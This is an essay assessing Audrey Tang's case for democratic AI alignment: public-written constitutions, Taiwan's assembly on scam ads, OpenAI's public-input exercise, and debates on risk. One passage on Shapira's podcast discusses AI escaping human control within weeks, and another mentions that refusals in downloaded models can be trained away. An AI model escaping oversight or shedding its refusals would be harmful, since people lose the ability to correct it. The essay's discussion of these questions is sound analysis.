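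They also ran BBQ, a test of social bias that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question about people doesn't give enough information to answer it. The public's model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

Tang has summarised the experiment by saying that the public's constitution produced a model "equally capable, but even more fair" than the experts' default. She is right about capability, and about fairness as measured by BBQ, but she leaves out the harmlessness result, which slightly favoured Anthropic's constitution and only just reached statistical significance. Her "default model" was also one that the researchers had trained for the comparison. Against Claude Instant 1.2, which Anthropic had released, the public's model was less biased on six of nine dimensions.

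Some of the public model's fairness advantage on BBQ may come from a tendency to avoid committing to an answer. The public's constitution pushed the model towards impartiality, and the unbiased answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions is that the story doesn't give enough information. Huang and colleagues found that the model also declined political questions more often, and that its answers matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less well. They trained only one model per constitution, so their results can't show how much the scores would vary if they trained each again.

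The researchers also did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles, but gave examples instead. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The first answer fits a constitution that prizes objectivity, but the researchers had chosen prompts likely to bring out differences. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a given principle.

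In the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic wrote that it had taken a principle on respect for disability rights from this research and added it to its constitution. The company did not replace its constitution with the public's, but this small change is the clearest case of an alignment assembly altering a model that people used.

### The 2024 assembly and the law on scam advertisements

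On 23 March 2024 the digital ministry held an online assembly with 450 citizens, working with two Taiwanese research institutes and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The topic was information integrity on large platforms, including whether platforms should regulate themselves or face more government supervision. Tang has said that the government texted 200,000 people at random to find participants, who then talked in 45 online rooms with an AI facilitator. This was much closer to a citizens' assembly than anything CIP had run in 2023. Random invitations don't guarantee a representative group, though, since only people with the time and interest will accept.

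Ten academics and other experts also gave their views, and it is hard to tell from the ministry's summary which conclusions came from them and which from the citizens. The assembly called for AI rules with public involvement, penalties and enforcement, and for platforms to provide "reliable verification mechanisms and certification" against false and fraudulent content.

Parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act that July. In Tang's account, the participants worked out how to stop advertisements in which scammers impersonate celebrities, and the law followed. A platform must now check that the celebrity has digitally signed the advertisement. If it doesn't check and somebody loses money, it must repay them. In a March 2026 talk on archive.tw, Tang said that 85% of participants had endorsed the core proposals and that such advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

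The timing does not fully support this account. Tang had told Serhan in 2023 that Taiwan had already amended its law on financial scams. Later that year, she described a rule that made platforms liable for a victim's loss if they had ignored a warning about the scam advertisement, and said that Facebook was removing such advertisements as a result. Platforms were therefore already liable before the assembly. Parliament then added a duty to verify advertisements in advance, which resembles the assembly's call for verification and certification. The assembly probably gave the government public backing for a stricter version of a policy it already had, much as the Uber consultation had done for the taxi rules.

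The 94% figure is Tang's own, and no independent check of it has appeared. Even if it is accurate, she goes too far in saying that the fall happened because "we gave people a voice". Platforms also faced large payments to victims, and she says the regulator could slow connections to any that refused to comply.

### Public input since 2025

OpenAI has since gone further than it did in 2023. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a set of sensitive prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those one of its models produced by applying the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

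OpenAI adopted some changes to the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected some. The process gave the public a more direct way to influence the rules for deployed models than any of the 2023 assemblies had. But it was not an alignment assembly in CIP's sense, because OpenAI chose the prompts, participants never saw or voted on one another's views, and nobody asked them whether the final changes reflected what they had meant. The 80% figure is also slightly inflated, because the model doing the comparison had learned from data on human preferences.

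The 2023 programme of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) also included an alignment assembly with Creative Commons on how Creative Commons should respond when AI companies train on openly licensed work. CIP has since tried other formats, including the Global Dialogues Challenge, which it presented at the OpenAI Forum. It also runs Weval, a platform where people write their own tests for AI systems, as one of its research directors explained at a conference in Oxford in March 2026.

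Tang hosted that conference with Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, according to the institute's *Civic AI Conference*. The event included a Pol.is poll on AI in care and public life. The fullest record, *Polis Deliberation Mirror* (2026), covers 24 to 26 March and lists 62 participants, 671 votes and 20 statements. Of those who voted on each statement, 94% agreed that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them, and 93% that people should be told when AI helps decide about their benefits, housing or health. Sixty-two percent agreed with slowing down on AI until its effects are better understood, and 24% disagreed.

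Conference guests do not represent the public, and they do not seem to have written the poll's statements. All 20 statements date from the day before the conference, and the record marks only one account as an author. The opinion groups also look unstable. The Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026), a second report on the same poll, lists 61 participants and 551 votes, so it probably uses an earlier count. In that report, support for offering families imperfect AI tools to help care for a seriously ill relative ranges from 0% in one group to 94% in another. In the fuller record, support in the three groups is 38%, 45% and 100%. With so few voters, a modest change in the data was enough to change the groups.

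## The argument that the public should shape AI

The assemblies tried out ways for the public to write rules for AI. Tang's reasons for thinking that it should write them are scattered through the interview, but they fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. Many of AI's harms appear only when huge numbers of people use it, and its makers can't observe them directly.
2. The people affected know things that mainstream training disregards.
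3. By deliberating, they can turn that knowledge into a rough consensus on how AI should behave.
4. They or the companies can then retrain or tailor models to match.

Tang concludes that AI should fit local people, not the other way around. The TIME entry includes most of this argument, but the first premise appears only in the Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript.

### Four meanings of "democratic AI"

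People who call for democratic AI often want different things. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguish between democratising AI's use, development, profits and governance. The first three widen access, which isn't always good. A drug-discovery tool is useful to fairly few researchers, but anyone who has it could also look for new toxins. The paper therefore puts governance first, since the public may prefer to restrict access. Divya Siddarth of CIP is a co-author, so this distinction comes partly from Tang's own circle.

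"Governance" is still a broad word, since a public that decides how a chatbot discusses politics has much less power than one that can stop a company from building the next model.

| What "democratic AI" can mean | What it would look like | Do Tang's pillars reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access | Anyone can use and adapt a model | Yes, the first pillar |
| Public say over behaviour | Citizens write the rules a model follows | Yes, the second pillar |
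| Public say over whether and how fast to build | Citizens can delay or stop a new model | No |
| Public control of the companies | Citizens or their representatives can overrule management | No |

Participants in the survey that Serhan described could agree that governments should slow AI down, but nobody had promised to act on their answer. Tang has since backed laws that make it easier for customers to leave a company. She often cites a Utah law that requires social networks to let users take their contacts with them, and she wants AI services to do the same. That would put pressure on companies, but it would not give customers a vote on what those companies build.

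The two pillars can also conflict, because an assembly might want to keep a model away from the general public. Tang did not tell Serhan which pillar should take priority in that case. She has been clearer that access is not enough, saying in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that a country that gains computing power but not local alignment has "given up the sovereignty of alignment".

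### Harms that the makers cannot see

Tang uses social media as her example for the first premise. She told Serhan that the harms were hard to observe when the networks connected only a few groups of university alumni. They appeared once the networks were large, when nobody had a systematic way to report them and some public agencies already relied on Facebook for their web pages.

In the summer of 2023, she gave a more technical reason in *Conversation with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Harris and Raskin are American critics of social media. She said that other companies build products on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI can say that any harm happens downstream, and it has no easy way to collect evidence of that harm.

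Raskin pointed out that public scoreboards work for sudden harms with an obvious cause, but not for slow, diffuse ones. He had learned only from a medical test that he had high levels of mercury and arsenic in his body. Asking people about a harm they can't feel won't reveal it, so the fact that AI's makers overlook harms doesn't show that the public would notice them.

Tang's answer was large-scale ethnography, which would gather and combine many people's accounts of how their lives had changed. The combined accounts could reveal a pattern that no single person would notice. This seems to me a sound case for monitoring, but it supports a reporting system more than a vote on principles. Developers can also learn a good deal by themselves. Seger and colleagues note that developers who release a model in stages discover uses and misuses they had not imagined.

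### Epistemic injustice, in Fricker's sense and in Tang's

The philosopher Miranda Fricker described two kinds of injustice in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice, as when the police disbelieve a witness because he is black. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to make sense of their own experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. Her example is women who suffered sexual harassment before there was a name for it.

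Tang applies the term to whole communities and to the way companies train models, even where no listener is prejudiced. Her best example comes from Doom Debates (2026), a podcast on catastrophic risk. She said that the digital record of some communities in Kenya and India consists largely of stereotypes about them, and that this had led a model to wrongly diagnose malnutrition in a real case. This is fairly close to hermeneutical injustice, since the fault lies in the shared material the model learned from.

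But Tang also includes communities that simply have "different social norms", which are not a form of knowledge. Everybody has a reason to want a model's wrong diagnosis corrected, but when a model offends a community's sense of propriety, somebody has to decide whose standards should prevail. The word "injustice" makes that question look more settled than it is. A chart in Tang's essay *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025) shows that GPT's values match local people's less well the further their culture is from that of the United States. This is good evidence of a mismatch in values, but it doesn't show whose values a model should follow.

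### Who takes part, and what if they disagree?

People who volunteer for a consultation are likely to care about the subject more than most people do. Seger and colleagues think consultations with volunteers have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy, and recommend choosing participants by lot. Taiwan selected 447 people this way in 2024 to mirror the population.

Selection by lot deals with self-selection but makes the second premise harder to satisfy. About one in forty people in Taiwan is officially Indigenous, so an assembly of 447 would have about eleven Indigenous members. A representative sample is a good way to find out what the country thinks, but it includes too few members of a small community to be a good source on what that community knows. Tang wants both kinds of information, so she probably needs two steps, in which the community sets out the problem and a wider assembly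 then considers it.

The third premise also assumes that a consensus exists. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley objects to a picture of democracy in which an authentic community of good people already agrees on what is right, and ideological minorities have to go along. Some of Tang's language about local communities is open to this objection. A community can be wrong, and it can treat its dissenters badly.

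An interviewer on archive.tw asked Tang what happens if 80% of people share a bad view. She replied that the 80% would still have to win over the smaller groups, and that any coalition of about 10% should be able to veto the worst 10% of the proposals that concern it. She called this "consent, not consensus". Such a veto would protect small groups much more than the software has in practice, because the Pol.is score lets a large group's enthusiasm outweigh a small group's reluctance, and Anthropic's experiment gave nobody a veto. But it would do little for a dissenter who doesn't belong to a coalition of about 10%.

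### A hard case

Suppose an Indigenous community wants AI models to refuse to describe a sacred ceremony, because only initiated members are allowed to know the details. Most of the country wants models to answer, because ethnographers published those details long ago.

Tang would first let each community tailor its own model. That works for questions such as how an assistant should address elders, where the behaviour affects only the people who chose it. It fails here because the community objects to outsiders learning about the ceremony from everyone else's models.

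A joint assembly might not settle it either. Suppose 95% of the Indigenous group and 30% of the majority support refusal, while 5% and 70% respectively support answering. Multiplying the shares, as Pol.is roughly does, gives 0.29 for refusal and 0.04 for answering. The minority's view ranks higher, which is a point in the method's favour. But both scores are far below the 0.723 that a statement needed in Anthropic's experiment, so neither statement would enter the constitution, and the model would keep doing what it was originally trained to do, which is probably to answer. The calculation also assumes that the software recognises the Indigenous participants as a group, which is doubtful if there are only eleven.

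A veto has a similar problem. The community can block a new rule requiring models to answer, but that doesn't help if models already answer by default. The majority could also veto a rule requiring them to refuse. Somebody has to decide beforehand which default applies and whom the proposal mainly "concerns", and deliberation can't settle those questions without already assuming the answers.

Tang's best reply would be to look for a third option. A model's answer could mention that the ceremony exists and that the community restricts knowledge of it, then direct people to the community's own account. Many people on both sides might accept this, as both camps in the Uber dispute accepted insurance. If they didn't, I think the community would have to base its claim on a right to control its sacred knowledge, and a court or parliament would have to recognise that right. Young women in the community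 who wanted to learn what only men may know would need a similar protection against the community.

### Who sets the question, and who has to obey?

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn against "participation-washing", in which talk of participation covers up involvement that exploits a community or takes from it without giving much back. In their 2022 version, they distinguish participation as work, such as labelling data, from participation as consultation and as justice. Sharvari Bondre, writing for the ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes a common failing of consultation, in which developers define the problem and choose the design before asking communities about a fixed set of options.

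The 2023 assemblies are open to this criticism, since the companies had already decided to build the models. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to measure how much power a company gives up:

- **Level 0:** The company decides alone.
- **Level 1:** The public informs the decision, but the company chooses the question and interprets the answer.
- **Level 2:** The public produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
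- **Level 3:** The result is binding, as long as it is feasible.
- **Level 4:** Certain events, such as plans to deploy a new model, automatically trigger a binding process.
- **Level 5:** The public also controls when and how such processes happen.

On these definitions, the assemblies with OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues point out that binding a company to a badly informed or unrepresentative process could lock in a poor decision, so it is reasonable to begin with advice. This justification weakens with time, though, and OpenAI's 2025 exercise still left every decision to the company.

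Writing a model's principles also gives the public less control than it may appear to. In The Strategist's *The people's AI will strengthen, not scupper, democracy*, Tang presents it as good news that the model with a public constitution was "equally capable", but an equally capable model can do equally dangerous things. The principles affect which requests it refuses. That matters a great deal when millions of people use the model through a company's website, but less once somebody can download it and train the refusals away. Tang concedes in AI Frontiers that open models can make malicious use easier, and hopes that citizen-led checks will compensate.

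Local retraining has become more practical since 2023. On Doom Debates, Tang described a small model, launched by OpenAI and an organisation on whose board she sits, that a community can run on its own machines and use to enforce its standards. But she had earlier told the American law professor Lawrence Lessig, in a conversation published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, that communities must not lag far behind the top laboratories. A community may well choose a model that works much better over one that respects its standards.

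### Why not leave it to parliament?

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) rejects the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation isn't needed for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses up resources in ways that can be unjust. He would rather make the agencies that already govern technology more democratic.

I find this a persuasive objection to holding an assembly on every design choice. A single parent with two jobs has little time to deliberate about chatbots, and elected representatives exist partly so that she doesn't have to. On archive.tw, Tang answered the concern about time by saying that people will take part if the issue affects their child and they can do something about it, which seems optimistic.

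Tang has a better answer to the charge of duplication. In a November 2025 interview on archive.tw, she said that assemblies should find new issues and define common values, while parliament and the executive continue to make and deliver policy. The law on scam advertisements followed this division of work, and Himmelreich could accept much of it. His alternative is also weaker where no agency has authority over a model, such as when a foreign company decides how its chatbot will treat Taiwanese users.

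Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions. They allow that democratising AI may have real drawbacks, and conclude only that people should not dismiss it too early. Tang's argument needs a stronger conclusion to show that companies should obey an assembly.

### The race to safety

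Tang meant the "race to safety" to work even when people disagree about the future. She told Serhan that people in different countries imagine 2030 differently but could still agree on which immediate harms to tackle in the next 12 months, before the many elections of 2024.

Tang made the argument more fully in her conversation with Harris and Raskin. She compared the people who wanted to make AI safe while building it, and those who wanted to "shut it all down", to the advocates of open source and free software, who have different ideologies but do much the same things in the short term. She said that both camps at the March 2023 assembly had agreed that democracies should not depend on systems nobody can inspect, that companies should forecast and warn of harm as well as be liable for it, and that governments should regulate enough to identify and sanction companies that refuse to co-operate.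 She proposed judging companies by how quickly they fix a harm after somebody reports it, as security researchers do with software bugs.

This is sensible politics, and it fits Taiwan's later law on scam advertisements well. But a 12-month horizon favors one of the two camps. Someone who wants to stop AI development loses something every year it continues, while the other side gets most of what it wants. Tang's own wording shows the problem, because in that conversation "race to safety" names both one camp and the common ground.

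### What the argument says about catastrophe

Tang signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yet her argument starts from people reporting harms they have felt, which would be impossible after an extinction. She partly accepted this limit when she told Harris and Raskin that existing security institutions should deal with biological and nuclear dangers, because they know the choke points, such as DNA synthesis laboratories. The public, she said, should concentrate on diffuse harms to trust, for which no institution is responsible.

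Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, pressed Tang on a danger that fits neither category: an AI system that improves itself so fast that people lose control within weeks. Tang agreed that this could happen, but argued that smaller disasters will come first and that societies can learn from them, as Taiwan learned from SARS before COVID-19. Shapira replied that her proposals would be fine with a century of trial and error, but that there may not be time for that. Tang's example rather supports his point, since Taiwan had 17 years between the two epidemics.

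Tang refused to estimate the probability of catastrophe, calling it "not a number", because researchers can't reliably interpret what happens inside today's models. Shapira said even a range of 10% to 90% would rule out one in a million. Tang would not rule out a risk that low or say the risk was above 1%, although she put the chance of a nuclear war that halves the world's population by 2100 at roughly 50%. I don't think this position is stable. Anyone deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile needs a rough idea of the risk, and signing the statement suggests she has one.

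Shapira's preferred precaution was an international off switch built into AI chips. Tang thought it defensible but unlikely to win support, like a plan to stop all refrigeration to save the ozone layer. She would rather invest in measurement and models that people can inspect, much as governments pushed industry to replace the chemicals in fridges. She admitted that if humanity fails to switch to such models, "we're certainly doomed".

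Ordinary people can't estimate the chance that a model will escape control, but experts have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Seger and colleagues list acceptable levels of risk among the questions that democratic discussion might help settle. The case for public input is arguably strongest on whether to build AI and how fast, which Tang's two pillars leave out.

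### From democratic alignment to Civic AI

Tang left the ministry in May 2024 to promote *Plurality*, a book she wrote with the economist Glen Weyl and more than 100 collaborators. According to TIME's profile that month, *Plurality* argues that AI strengthens control from above while blockchains break societies apart, and that technology should instead help people co-operate across their differences. The book made the interview's argument part of a broad political philosophy, but gave engineers little to test. Tang later said on archive.tw that people had wanted something more concrete.

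She and Caroline Green, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, responded with the "6-Pack of Care", which they discussed on the institute's podcast Accelerating AI Ethics (2025). It draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care, which concerns how people notice and meet one another's needs. Tang set out six requirements in a March 2026 talk on archive.tw:

- **Attentiveness:** find out what the people closest to a problem can see.
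- **Responsibility:** make someone accountable for failures.
- **Competence:** check that the system works, and keep its failures small.
- **Responsiveness:** let people who suffer harm contest the result and force a repair.
- **Solidarity:** use open standards, so that people are free to leave.
- **Symbiosis:** make sure that every system can hand over its work or shut down.

Attentiveness restates the first two premises of Tang's 2023 argument. The rights to contest, leave and shut down are mostly new, and they improve the argument because a community no longer has to rely on a single assembly getting everything right. In 2023 Tang talked about retraining mainstream models or persuading companies to adapt them. She now also imagines many small assistants, each belonging to a school, clinic or neighbourhood. She calls such an assistant a "Kami", after the Japanese spirits of particular places,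 and the approach "Civic AI". She readily admits that this approach would be less efficient than one system for everyone.

Her claims about other methods have become bolder, too. The title of her AI Frontiers essay says alignment "cannot" be top-down. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* is more careful, calling existing methods "indispensable" for technical safeguards and presenting care as a complement to them. I think the institute's version is right, because being able to switch off its own assistant doesn't protect a neighbourhood from a dangerous model in somebody else's data centre.

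Tang's Oxford talk in March 2026 fits badly with what she had told Serhan. In the interview, she said that nobody should rush towards deliberation among machines, and in January 2026 she told Shapira that people would find its results alien if they had not taken part themselves. At Oxford, she cited sessions in which hundreds of AI agents had deliberated on behalf of real people, and she treated the 85% support for aligning AI through democratic processes as a sign of what those people thought.

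The other is "reverse alignment", the subject of an August 2026 event published by archive.tw (2026). The host introduced it as the question of how humans align with AI. In Tang's own account on archive.tw, institutions and society should change shape "in the image of the tools we now use", meaning they should become distributed, like the internet and neural networks. She is asking institutions to adapt, not telling individuals to obey a model. But institutions consist of people, and in 2023 she complained that people had to adapt to mainstream AI.
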